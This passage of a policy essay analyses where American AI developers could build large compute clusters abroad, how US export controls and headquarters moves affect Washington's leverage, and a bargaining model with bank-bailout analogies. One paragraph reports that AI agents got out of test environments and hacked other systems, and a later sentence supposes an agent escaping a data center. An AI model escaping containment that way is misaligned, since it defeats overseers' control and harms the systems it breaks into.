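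Keeping the full gigawatt at one site also concentrates the risk. Epoch AI estimates that the servers and networking for a gigawatt of IT power cost about $26 billion. A developer that used the site only to serve users could redirect them elsewhere after an attack, though with slower responses. A developer in the middle of a training run could restart from a saved copy of the model, but only if it had another large cluster free, and companies rarely keep one idle. OpenAI would therefore take a considerable risk by making Abu Dhabi its main training site. Phillips-Robins and his coauthors model the war only as a delay. An 18-month delay moves the Emirates from the top two to fourth, which seems lenient for a country where missiles have already hit data centers.

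Saudi Arabia is further behind. Humain says its plans for more than six gigawatts are on schedule despite the war, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية. Humain was looking to raise an initial $2.5 billion for data centers. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 66 megawatts, while six gigawatts would cost $228 billion. Humain can borrow against the money it raises and is backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, but it is still far from six gigawatts.

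### Does Gulf money pull the chips with it?

The Gulf states can offer capital as well as land and energy. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, mentions reports that regional funds were discussing taking part in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI. A round that size would pay for half to four fifths of a gigawatt of data center capacity, enough to influence where a company builds.

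A developer can spend Gulf money anywhere. An Emirati fund that buys shares in OpenAI profits as much from a data center in Texas as from one in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirati government has promised Washington that it will finance matching capacity in the United States. Gulf money attracts chips to the region mainly when it is tied to a local project, such as Stargate UAE. Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips there and OpenAI will use them, which would give OpenAI a cluster without raising $38 billion itself.

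The Gulf also has customers. In November 2026 OpenAI signed a five-year agreement with a G42 subsidiary to bring its models to Emirati businesses, schools and government offices. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reports that a pilot for checking food import applications already runs on chips inside the Emirates, through OpenAI's local inference service. The pilot was running there before Stargate UAE was. Serving Emirati users therefore does not depend on Stargate UAE's gigawatt of capacity, and it could continue from smaller data centers if the large campus had problems.

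### Europe: cheap power in the wrong quantities

Europe has about 5 percent of the world's AI compute. Europe 2031 projects that the continent will reach about two gigawatts by the end of 2026, counting only sites of 10 megawatts or more. Phillips-Robins and his coauthors write that in June, all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe together appeared to have less computing power than the New Carlisle site alone.

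Norway is the most promising location for American companies today. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* describes a 42-megawatt site in southern Norway, owned by the American cloud company CoreWeave, with chips equivalent to 51,000 H100s. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a possible user but calls this speculative. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects that a site in the far north will reach 92 megawatts by the end of 2026. Epoch AI expects that site to hold the equivalent of 265,000 H100s, slightly more than the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi, presumably because it assumes newer chips.

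OpenAI also had plans for Narvik, where Data Center Map's *Stargate Norway* lists it as the tenant of a site owned by the British company Nscale and the Norwegian group Aker, with a first phase of 20 megawatts costing about $1 billion. Nscale probably also owns the chips at the larger site, where Epoch AI considers Microsoft the likely user. The two entries may describe different parts of one campus, or Microsoft may have taken capacity that Nscale first meant for OpenAI.

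Narvik is far too small for a leading run, but it could train a model that regulators recently considered frontier-scale. At 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed, a run of 10^26 operations, the size that the Diffusion Rule would have restricted abroad, would take about 11 days:

10^26 ÷ (265,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 953,000 seconds

A site that seems big enough only to serve local users when compared with the Memphis data center can therefore still do serious training, especially for a developer willing to be a year or two behind the leaders.

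Narvik's hydropower costs 4 to 5 cents per unit, compared with up to 10 cents elsewhere in Europe. If the unit is a kilowatt-hour and the cents are American, a 100-megawatt site running all year would save at most about $50 million there. It would earn that much in roughly eight days at the prices Phillips-Robins and his coauthors use, so a company would give up the cheaper power to open a few weeks earlier.

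In Europe, getting a grid connection for a data center is much harder than paying for the electricity. Kritik Bakis' *The Data Centers Have Arrived at the Edge of the Arctic Circle* quotes Kevin Restivo of the property firm CBRE, who says that power in Europe is scarce and that Norway "has absolutely exploded" as a location. European data centers used to concentrate around cities such as Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. Few sites there have enough power for a large AI cluster, so developers are going north, farther from their customers.

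In Britain, Nscale's *AI Infrastructure* advertises a campus at Loughton, near London, that can grow to 90 megawatts. The campus's fast connections to the City of London suit a company that serves banks. Nscale also has a site of roughly 240 megawatts in West Texas and plans to expand it to 1.2 gigawatts, 13 times Loughton's maximum. Since a British company plans so much more capacity in Texas than near London, an American developer is unlikely to find it easier to build in Britain.

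France has the largest plans in Europe. Europe 2031 projects that European capacity will reach almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, with nearly eight gigawatts (37 percent) in France, assuming that companies and governments mostly build what they have announced. France has nuclear power, and at least one of its projects is on the scale of a gigawatt. But Phillips-Robins and his coauthors conclude that the gigawatt-scale plans in France and Australia will "at best match what industry leaders built years earlier."

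The European Union's AI Gigafactories program, which is meant to support large computing clusters, has moved slowly. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, the same month the first NVIDIA chips arrived at Stargate Abilene. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 of them, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals, which it then postponed. Construction had not begun on any gigafactory by mid-2026.

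Europe could host a gigawatt-scale training cluster around 2030, but is unlikely to by the end of 2028. A developer could assemble several hundred megawatts sooner by renting capacity in Norway and elsewhere, and use it to serve European customers, run experiments, or handle the parts of reinforcement learning that can run at distant sites.

### Does a European site bring European rules?

The EU's AI Act might also make a developer hesitate. Since August 2, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI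 as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

These powers depend on where a company offers its models. Article 2 of the Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider or its chips are located. The Act also sets stricter duties for the most powerful models, and it presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 operations, wherever they took place. OpenAI and Anthropic face investigation although their largest known training sites are in Texas and Indiana.

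Building in Europe would therefore add little to a company's obligations under the AI Act if it already sells there. It could avoid the Act's duties for model providers only by giving up the European market. A developer that trained a model in Norway or France but sold it only outside Europe would have very few obligations to the Commission for that model.

The main uncertainty is how the Act applies before a developer releases a model. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and The Next Web (October 2026) reported that some lawyers think this exemption puts the companies' tests outside the Commission's authority. The exemption doesn't make a test in Norway riskier than one in Texas. But if an agent escaped from a data center in France, the French police and courts could more easily reach the people and machines involved.

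Other European rules do depend on location. Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, a data center with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power has to report on its energy use, and one above a megawatt generally has to reuse its waste heat unless the operator can show that this is not feasible. A developer also needs planning permission and a grid connection from local authorities. For a company already in the European market, these requirements make up most of the extra regulation that comes with a European site. The paperwork is a small expense for a $38 billion project, but a slow permit can delay it by a year.

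Building a site in Europe would also give European governments more leverage over a developer. A company with no assets in France can threaten to leave the French market if it dislikes a decision, but a company with a gigawatt of chips there would have to leave a great deal behind. Developers that want to escape demanding regulators, whether American or European, should find this unattractive.

### Asia: one large site and many plans

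Malaysia has come closest to building at American scale. The data center company DayOne had 473 megawatts at its Nusajaya site in Johor when the site ranked fifth in the world on Epoch AI's list. American sites have since outgrown it. Nusajaya has more than twice the power of Stargate UAE's first phase and was running before OpenAI had a finished building in Abu Dhabi.

The site shows that Johor can supply the power, but an American developer could use the site easily only if DayOne had room and no large Chinese tenants to complicate the licensing. Malaysia is also suspected of being a route for smuggling chips to China. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that trade data is consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled this way. Another scandal could prompt BIS to tighten the rules while a developer was still building.

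A developer that already had land and a power contract in Johor could perhaps reach several hundred megawatts by the end of 2028. It would have to double the size of Nusajaya to reach a gigawatt. This is possible in two years, judging by what SpaceXAI has done in Memphis, but there is no public plan for an American developer to do it.

India has room for much larger projects. Europe 2031 lists three announced projects, one of three gigawatts and two of one gigawatt each. Google said in October 2025 that it would invest about $15 billion over five years in an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, including a gigawatt-scale data center. At Epoch AI's average cost, $15 billion would buy about 400 megawatts of data center capacity, including chips, so Google would need partners or more money to fill a gigawatt. The five-year schedule also suggests that most of the capacity will arrive after 2028.

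India's problem is that projects take too long to finish. Phillips-Robins and his coauthors rank it fifth among their ten countries, and find that it would rise to second if it could finish projects a year sooner. Developers still have a reason to build there because India has a huge number of potential users, and in the next two years they will probably build mainly to serve those users.

South Korea had no major AI cluster in operation as of June 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and his coauthors, despite making much of the world's advanced memory. Companies have announced a three-gigawatt project and a one-gigawatt project there. OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK in October 2025 that covered possible data centers in the country. Those agreements do not commit anyone to build, and a project that is not yet under construction is unlikely to reach a gigawatt by the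 end of 2028.

Japan has long experience with supercomputers, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that it played only a marginal role in AI clusters. Europe 2031 mentions plans for sites of several hundred megawatts in Japan, Malaysia and Australia. The Japanese sites would be large enough to serve Japanese customers and to train on the scale of Narvik, but not for a leading training run.

Australia opened its first large AI cluster only recently. Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists a site in Melbourne with 18,400 NVIDIA GB300s and 41 megawatts, and estimates that it began operating in August 2026. Firmus owns the site, and the listing doesn't include a user. In December 2025, OpenAI signed a preliminary agreement with the Australian operator NextDC for a large campus in Sydney. Australia has space, and no country has a better status under US export controls, but Colossus 2 is thirty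 times as large as the Melbourne site is now.

### Where is export law the obstacle?

In most of these places, US export controls don't stop American developers from building. A developer can ship its own chips to Norway, France, Japan, South Korea, India or Australia without a license, but it could not switch on a leading cluster in any of them within two years. Abolishing all of BIS's remaining chip controls would not shorten the wait for a grid connection in Germany.

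Chips are also scarce. Europe 2031 notes that factories are already producing AI chips at close to maximum capacity, and concludes that hosting more of them in Europe would change their distribution but not the world total. If a developer has a building ready in Texas in March and another in Norway in October, it will probably send the chips it can get to Texas, even if the Norwegian site is cheaper and needs no license.

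In the Emirates, construction has limited the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE more than export law has. OpenAI has been free to send its own chips to the country since July 2026, but the builder did not finish the first buildings until about five months later. Years of uncertainty about chips may have made investors slower to start building, so export law may have caused some of the delay too. Law could become the obstacle again for the other 800 megawatts if G42 owns the chips and its exemption lapses in April 2027, and war could stop that expansion whatever the law allows.

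The rules for Malaysia affect how a project is set up more than its size, because they make it harder to use the local operators who already have land and power. This can delay a project by months, since the developer has to build a site or find a second-best one even when a local operator has a suitable site nearby.

Export law clearly limits what anyone can build in Saudi Arabia. Humain's approved chips would fill only about 100 megawatts, less than 2 percent of the six gigawatts it wants, and American developers need licenses there too. With unlimited licenses, Humain could plausibly finish several hundred megawatts of capacity by the end of 2028 that it cannot equip today, though it would still have to raise most of the $228 billion and build within range of Iranian missiles.

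## Could a developer escape US control by moving the whole company?

A developer that moved its headquarters abroad probably would not escape US control, because it would still have to buy chips that fall under US export law. It would also lose some of the privileges BIS gives American companies. But Washington would have much less power over chips the developer had already installed abroad, since it can restrict their resale and movement but cannot easily switch them off.

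A developer could move its parent company, managers and many of its researchers to London within a year or two, while its data centers stayed in Texas and Indiana. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so the developer would probably have to keep training there for several years. American authorities could regulate those data centers wherever the owner had its headquarters.

### What changes after a move to London

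Suppose a developer moves its headquarters and ultimate parent company from San Francisco to London. It owns the chips in its data centers in Norway, Malaysia and Abu Dhabi, and rents none of them to Chinese companies.

Nothing changes in Norway, because neither an American nor a British company needs a license to ship chips there. In Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the developer loses the exclusion for US-headquartered companies, so its next shipment needs a license.

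The outcome in Abu Dhabi is less certain. The Federal Register text gives license-free access to "U.S.-headquartered AI companies specified in the table." If one of the eight companies in that table moved its headquarters out of the US, it would no longer fit that description, but its name would stay in the table until BIS removed it. BIS has not explained what would happen then. The developer would probably lose its access, especially since BIS tied G42's longer-term approval to its becoming a US company.

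The licenses the developer would need also depend on which country it moved to. If it moved to Singapore, it would need a license to install chips there, which it didn't need as an American company. If it moved to China, it would need a license wherever it installed chips.

A developer might try to keep its privileges by creating a London parent for an operating company that stayed in San Francisco. As the Bureau of Industry and Security words the exclusion, a company headquartered in the US qualifies even without a US parent. The San Francisco company could therefore arguably still receive chips in Malaysia, although a Malaysian subsidiary owned directly by the London parent could not. But the managers and researchers would remain in California, under the same laws as before.

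The table shows which effects of a full move to London follow from the text of the rules and which are inferences.

| Transaction | After the move | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New chips for Norway or Japan | No license, as before | Text |
| New chips for Malaysia or the other four named countries | License | Text |
| New chips for the Emirates, if the developer was on the list | Probably a license | Inference from the list's wording |
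| New chips for Saudi Arabia | License, as before | Text |
| Continued use of chips already in Malaysia | Probably no license | Inference from the definition of a transfer |
| Renting from an American cloud company in Malaysia | Probably no license | Inference from the exclusion and BIS's view that renting is not an export |

A developer that rents its compute would lose little at first by moving abroad. Microsoft, as an American company, could still import AI chips into Malaysia and rent them to a British customer.

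The developer would still depend on US permission, because the foreign direct product rule would cover its new chips wherever it had its headquarters. Chips for its Norwegian site need no license today, but BIS could require one by amending its regulations.

### Staff, models and cloud suppliers

American researchers who moved to London would still be "US persons," whose work BIS can restrict in some cases. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023) notes that the first chip controls covered the activities of US persons and companies as well as exports. The restrictions on US persons apply to particular kinds of work, such as supporting certain missile programs or advanced chip production in China, and do not appear to prevent an American from training a commercial model for a British company. BIS would probably need new authority from Congress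 to forbid that, since its existing power over US persons' work mainly concerns weapons and foreign military or intelligence services.

The developer could also take its model weights along, now that BIS has dropped its export control on them. BIS could reinstate the control, but it would only apply to weights that had not already left the US.

American cloud companies would be harder to leave behind. Amazon owns the Indiana site that Anthropic uses, and it would remain under US law even if its tenant moved abroad. It could currently keep renting to a tenant that had moved to London. BIS could extend the November rule's test of a data center's remote customers to companies from more countries. But the test applies only to shipments and transfers of chips, so the government would need a different legal basis to stop Amazon from renting out chips already in Indiana.

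### What Washington can do about installed chips

The owner of chips abroad can usually keep using them without asking permission. BIS's clearest power is over changes, such as a reexport, a sale or a switch to Chinese customers.

Moving the headquarters probably does not count as such a change, because the same Malaysian subsidiary would still be using the same chips for the same purpose. A developer could therefore fill its Malaysian site with chips while it was still an American company and then move to London. BIS might object if the company had already planned the move when it imported the chips, and it could refuse a license for the next shipment.

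Cutting off a developer's supply of new chips would hurt it more the longer the cutoff lasted. If the record for compute at a single site kept doubling every seven months, a cluster that matched the record when its supply stopped would have an eighth of the record compute after 21 months and about 3 percent after three years. The developer could still serve customers and train useful models, but it would no longer be at the frontier unless it found much more efficient ways to train.

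BIS can also put a company on the Entity List if it finds the company's activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Exporters then need additional licenses when that company is a party to a transaction, and they can't use most license exceptions (Federal Register, 2025). The developer might then need a license even for replacement parts.

In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatened foreign companies involved in evading its new rule with Entity List designations and temporary export bans. Moving a headquarters openly is not evasion, but the general standard for listing is broad, and an administration determined to punish a departing developer could try to use it. The administration could also remove the developer from the UAE list or press the host country to intervene.

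Washington cannot easily repossess the hardware. American officials have no right to enter a Norwegian data center and disconnect it, so Washington would need help from Norway's government or courts. Norwegian authorities would have little reason to act against a company that had broken no law and employed people in Norway. The chip rules also don't require exporters to build in a remote off switch.

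Washington may not know what is happening at a foreign site if the chips arrived without a license and the reporting conditions that come with one. Just Security warned that after the July change the US government had less visibility, legal authority and freedom to act in the Gulf.

### Would location checks change this?

Congress is considering a requirement that would help the government locate exported chips. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal against smuggling. The main bill is the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. In mid-November, it was not yet law, and lawmakers were still negotiating whether to include it in the annual defense bill.

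Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, lists inspections, statements by the company and electronic "pings" as possible ways to comply. In a ping, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least about 57 milliseconds to answer a server in Oslo. The chip also has to identify itself with a secret key, or another machine could answer in its place.

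In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. According to Newsroom America, they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm it. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is not neutral, but NVIDIA designs the chips and seems capable of checking their approximate location.

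The committee's text lets the Commerce Department choose the method and gives it up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text mentions only "periodic" inspections, which would give a smuggler time to prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sensible, since a smuggler who knows an inspector is coming could fill the racks with borrowed chips.

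The requirement would apply to chips that a company exports, reexports or transfers within a country, so chips already installed in Norway would probably be exempt until somebody moved or sold them. The bill's mechanism is also meant to detect diversion to forbidden destinations. If a developer moved its headquarters to London and left its chips in Norway, a location check would correctly show that the chips were still in Norway and would not stop them from running.

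### Manus: from China to Singapore to Meta

The closest real example of a company trying to change its nationality is Manus, a startup founded in China that makes an AI agent (software that carries out tasks for a user). Manus moved to Singapore in 2025 and announced on December 29 that it was joining Meta. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports that Meta said no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. On paper, it looked like a deal between two non-Chinese companies because, as Chambers notes, the company that ran Manus was registered in Singapore and the buyer in Delaware.

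China's Commerce Ministry nevertheless announced a review on January 8. The review would examine whether the deal complied with the rules on technology exports and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China to Review Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Chinese regulators probe Meta’s acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that officials were also asking whether Manus had needed an export license to move to Singapore. The Next Web describes the ministry as treating "a team, a system, and operational know-how" as the exported technology.

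In March, the authorities called the two founders to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). On April 27, China's main economic planning agency banned the acquisition in a one-line statement, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains that the ban came under China's security review of foreign investment and was probably the first publicly reported ban of its kind in AI. China stopped the deal under its investment rules, although the ministry had started with export controls.

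The practical result is much less clear. Meta had closed the deal in December and already integrated Manus's operations, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, reported that it was unclear how Meta could unwind the purchase. Quartz reported that former Manus employees kept working at Meta's Singapore office while Manus's founders were stuck in China. Even if Meta returned the shares and the software, its engineers would keep the knowledge they had gained.

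An American developer that left would face a different kind of pressure. Beijing's strongest hold over Manus was that its two founders were in China, and American officials have no general power to keep executives in the country during a regulatory review. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States does screen foreign takeovers, and would probably review a developer's sale to an Emirati fund, but a developer that moved abroad under its existing American owners might avoid that review. Unlike Manus, though, a frontier developer needs gigawatts of its own chips. It could move its researchers and models to London and still need Washington's permission for some of its hardware.

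### Has an American developer tried to leave?

There seems to be no well-documented case of an American frontier developer threatening to move its headquarters out of the United States to escape federal conditions. The known threats concern other governments. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. Companies may have threatened the US government in private, but there is no good evidence that they have.

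Britain has courted at least one American developer, Anthropic. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which a comment published by the University of Oxford (2026) called unprecedented against an American company. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* reported that staff at Britain's technology department responded by drafting proposals ranging from a larger London office to a dual stock listing. The prime minister's office supported the work, and officials planned to present the proposals to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, during a visit in late May.

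Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London* gives a similar account, but both articles rely on the same Financial Times report, so neither independently confirms the other. The reported proposals did not include moving Anthropic's headquarters. A bigger office would bring more researchers to London, and a listing would give Anthropic access to British investors. Neither would provide a large training cluster, which Britain could not offer in 2026.

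### Chips outside the American supply chain

The developer's last option for escaping US control would be to stop using chips that fall under US law. Buying from a British or South Korean designer would not achieve this, because the designer would normally have its best chips made by TSMC or Samsung, which both use American equipment. A developer that designed its own chips would have the same problem.

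BIS also regulates the factories that make chips for outside designers. By default, a factory has to presume that an advanced logic chip is a data center chip in the strictest category, 3A090.a. BIS treats designers it has approved or authorized more favorably, and others need to show that the presumption is wrong. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule narrowed the ways some designers can do this, depending on where they or their ultimate parent companies are. According to BIS's summary, the change affects designers in places that need a license for advanced chips. A developer that moved to Singapore and started designing chips there could therefore face more obstacles than one in London.

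That leaves Chinese chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend series. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, performed roughly 750 to 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP was therefore about 12,500, or four fifths of an H100's and a fifth of a Blackwell Ultra's. That is good enough for serious training if a developer can get enough chips and electricity.

Supply was the bigger problem. Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would go to companies in China. Even if all of them had been 910Cs and Huawei had sold every one to a single foreign developer, they would have equaled only about 42,000 Blackwell Ultras:

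200,000 × 12,500 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 41,700

Huawei has probably increased production since then, but Chinese developers are short of compute too and would compete for the extra chips. A company outside China could perhaps buy enough Huawei chips for a modest cluster, but it could hardly plan a gigawatt site around them.

Chinese chips might not be free of US law either. BIS warned in May 2025 that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made in violation of American export rules, in which case General Prohibition 10 could make it illegal to buy or use them without permission. A developer that had moved to London might ignore the warning, but it would risk losing access to NVIDIA's chips. It would also have to adapt its training software to Huawei's hardware, which could take its engineers months.

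## When do fewer sites abroad strengthen a government's hand?

Suppose Washington wants a developer to accept a condition for building its next cluster at home, such as regular inspections. The developer will accept if a site at home with the condition is worth at least as much to it as the best site abroad without the condition. Washington's leverage (L), meaning the costliest condition it could impose before the developer would rather build elsewhere, is therefore:

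L = V(home) − V(best alternative)

V is what the developer expects to gain from a site after paying for it, including the advantage of opening early. Export controls affect the second term because they can make a site in Abu Dhabi slower to open, less certain or impossible, while they don't affect a site in Texas.

### Closing the best site

Suppose the next cluster is worth 100 units to the developer in the United States, 85 in the Gulf and 70 in Europe. The units are arbitrary, and probably only the developers know the real figures. While the Gulf is open, L, the value the developer would lose by building at the best site abroad instead of at home, is 15. If Washington closes the Gulf, the best site left abroad is Europe, and L doubles to 30. A security requirement that lowers the value of the US site by 20 units would send the cluster to the Gulf if the Gulf were open, but the developer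 would accept it if Europe were the only alternative.

If Europe is worth 84 instead of 70, closing the Gulf only raises L from 15 to 16, because the developer switches its plans from Abu Dhabi to Norway and loses one unit. Closing a site adds at most the difference in value between that site and the next best one, and closing Europe while the Gulf stays open adds nothing. So a control increases Washington's leverage only if it blocks or delays the best alternative.

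The gap also depends on what the cluster is for. Losing the best foreign site might hurt a developer a lot if it wants to train a leading model, because few other sites would be suitable. If the cluster is for serving users, Europe may well be worth 84.

Washington can also raise L by making American sites more valuable. Phillips-Robins and his coauthors estimate that a year's delay reduces an American site's value by about 5 percent, or 5 units on this scale. If local opposition delays the Texas site by a year, L falls from 15 to 10. If the government gets the site connected to the grid a year sooner, L rises from 15 to 20, and the gain is the same however good the European option is.

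### An uncertain license

A license requirement does not usually close a country outright. Suppose the developer thinks it has even odds of getting a license for the Gulf, and would build in Europe if BIS refused:

0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 70 = 77.5

| Situation | Value of the alternative | L |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf open, Europe at 70 | 85 | 15 |
| Even odds of a Gulf license, Europe at 70 | 77.5 | 22.5 |
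| Gulf closed, Europe at 70 | 70 | 30 |
| Gulf open, Europe at 84 | 85 | 15 |
| Gulf closed, Europe at 84 | 84 | 16 |

The figure of 22.5 holds only if the developer has to give up its American site before it knows whether it will get the license. If the offer at home stays open, the developer can apply for the Gulf license first and accept Washington's condition only if BIS turns it down. It then loses nothing by applying, so L is back to 15. Uncertainty helps Washington only if the developer loses something by waiting for an answer, such as its place in the queue for power or chips.

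Delay usually lowers a project's value. If a year's delay takes about 5 units off the Gulf's value too, a license certain to arrive after a year lowers that value to 80 and raises L to 20. BIS would have to delay the project for about three years to bring the Gulf down to 70, level with Europe. By the same measure, the five-month wait for the first licenses under the 2025 framework lowered the Gulf's value by about 2 units. A developer racing its competitors may value its time much more, and then even a short delay could matter.

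### Conditions that follow the company

A developer can usually move only its next cluster abroad. If it has three clusters in the United States and builds a fourth in Abu Dhabi, it still has to meet any conditions on the first three.

Moving the fourth cluster abroad doesn't help a developer avoid a condition that applies to the company wherever it builds. For example, a law requiring American developers to test every model before release would lower the value of a site in Texas and a site in Abu Dhabi by the same amount. If that amount were 20 units, the Texas site would be worth 80 and the Abu Dhabi site 65, so the developer would still build in Texas. It would have to move the whole company to escape the law.

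Washington has some power over AI developers that does not depend on where their clusters are. In June 2026, for example, it required a developer to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity*, 2026). *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, suggests that jurisdiction over American data center operators may be Washington's second most far-reaching lever over AI abroad, after chip controls. That jurisdiction could become more important if other countries find substitutes for American chip technology.

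The formula therefore matters most for conditions that depend on location, such as building standards, site inspections and taxes on a site. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that if one jurisdiction taxes data centers, companies may train and run their models in another, and that coordination between jurisdictions would reduce the problem. Coordination would help with security rules too. If the Emirates imposed the same condition as Washington, the developer could avoid it only by going to Europe, and L would be 30. Washington would have as much leverage as if it had closed the Gulf, and American companies could still build there.

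### Leaving or complaining

Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, distinguishes between "exit," or taking one's business elsewhere, and "voice," or staying and complaining. Montesquieu thought that rulers had to govern more wisely once merchants could move their wealth abroad through bills of exchange. Adam Smith observed that a landowner is tied to the country where the land lies, while an owner of capital can take it to another country to avoid a burdensome tax. A developer planning a cluster can likewise take the project to another country, but once the cluster is built, it is tied to its location as land is.

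Hirschman was less enthusiastic about exit, because by his time capital often fled from social reforms or taxes on the rich. A threat to leave can stop a good policy as easily as a bad one. Whether more leverage over developers would be good depends on what Washington would ask of them.

Hirschman expected exit to be a weak weapon in the largest and most powerful countries, where owners of capital feel they have nowhere else to go and so try to influence public opinion and policy instead. By that reasoning, American AI companies would lobby a lot and very rarely leave, which seems about right so far. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes OpenAI's warnings that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with little oversight. It also cites OpenAI's response to a British consultation on copyright, which mentions companies' "strategic decisions on where to train models."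 Such a hint should influence the British government more than the American one, because a developer gives up much less by not building in Britain than by not building in the United States.

If Hirschman is right, closing off foreign sites should produce more lobbying, but Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) disagree in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*. In their model, a government takes something from a citizen, who can leave, put up with it or protest. If the citizen protests, the government either gives back what it took or ignores the protest, and the citizen then decides whether to leave. Working backward from that decision, they find that the government gives in only if the citizen would leave if ignored and the government values keeping the citizen more than what it took. Protest by a citizen who cannot leave therefore achieves nothing, and a citizen who knows this stays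 quiet.

In the example, a condition that takes 20 units from the developer leaves it with 80 at home. While the Gulf is open, it can get 85 there, so its threat to leave is credible. Closing the Gulf leaves it with at most 70 abroad, so Washington can ignore its complaints.

While developers can build in the Gulf, Washington has to choose between keeping a cluster at home and insisting on its condition. A government that wants the cluster more will drop the condition, while one that cares more about the condition will insist on it and lose the cluster. Closing the Gulf lets the first government keep its condition and the second keep the cluster.

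Clark and colleagues also show why it is hard to tell who has power by watching who complains. A government that expects a condition to drive a developer away may never propose it, so the developer never has to threaten to leave. There is no well-documented case of an American frontier developer threatening to move its headquarters over federal conditions. That could mean that developers have nowhere to go, or that Washington has not asked for anything they would leave over.

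### HSBC and Wells Fargo

Their model barely accounts for companies that influence policy through donations or friends in government. The bank rescues of 2008 let us compare that kind of influence with the power of a good outside option. *Structural power and bank bailouts* (Culpepper and Reinke, 2014) compares how the American and British governments tried to bring all their large banks, including the healthy ones, into their rescue programs. Healthy banks did not want state capital because it made the government a shareholder and made them look as if they had needed a bailout.

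HSBC was one of Britain's largest banks but earned only about 20 percent of its profits there. It refused government capital and made clear that it would go to court if the government insisted. Wells Fargo was about as healthy and did not want the capital either, but it made 95 percent of its loans to American borrowers, even after buying a bank with some foreign business. It took the capital after American officials warned reluctant banks that "your regulator will require it in any circumstance."

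Unlike the British program, the American one made healthy banks share the cost of the rescue. The American government later earned over $4 billion from rights to buy shares in the nine largest banks, including $3 billion from banks that had not needed help. By 2012 the British government had a paper loss of £32 billion on the two banks it had rescued. The American banks had better access to officials than the British ones, and the Treasury Secretary was a former head of Goldman Sachs. Culpepper and Reinke therefore doubt that lobbying explains why healthy American banks got worse terms than HSBC.

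This is good evidence that outside options matter, though it comes from a few days of crisis, and a developer can usually take months to choose a site. It is much weaker evidence that export controls strengthen Washington's hand. HSBC did not leave London, and its outside option was its income from Asia, which British regulators could not easily threaten. American officials could hurt Wells Fargo's business at home, so they did not need to shut it out of foreign markets. A developer with most of its large clusters in Texas and Indiana is more like Wells Fargo, whether or not it can also build in Abu Dhabi.

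### After the site is built

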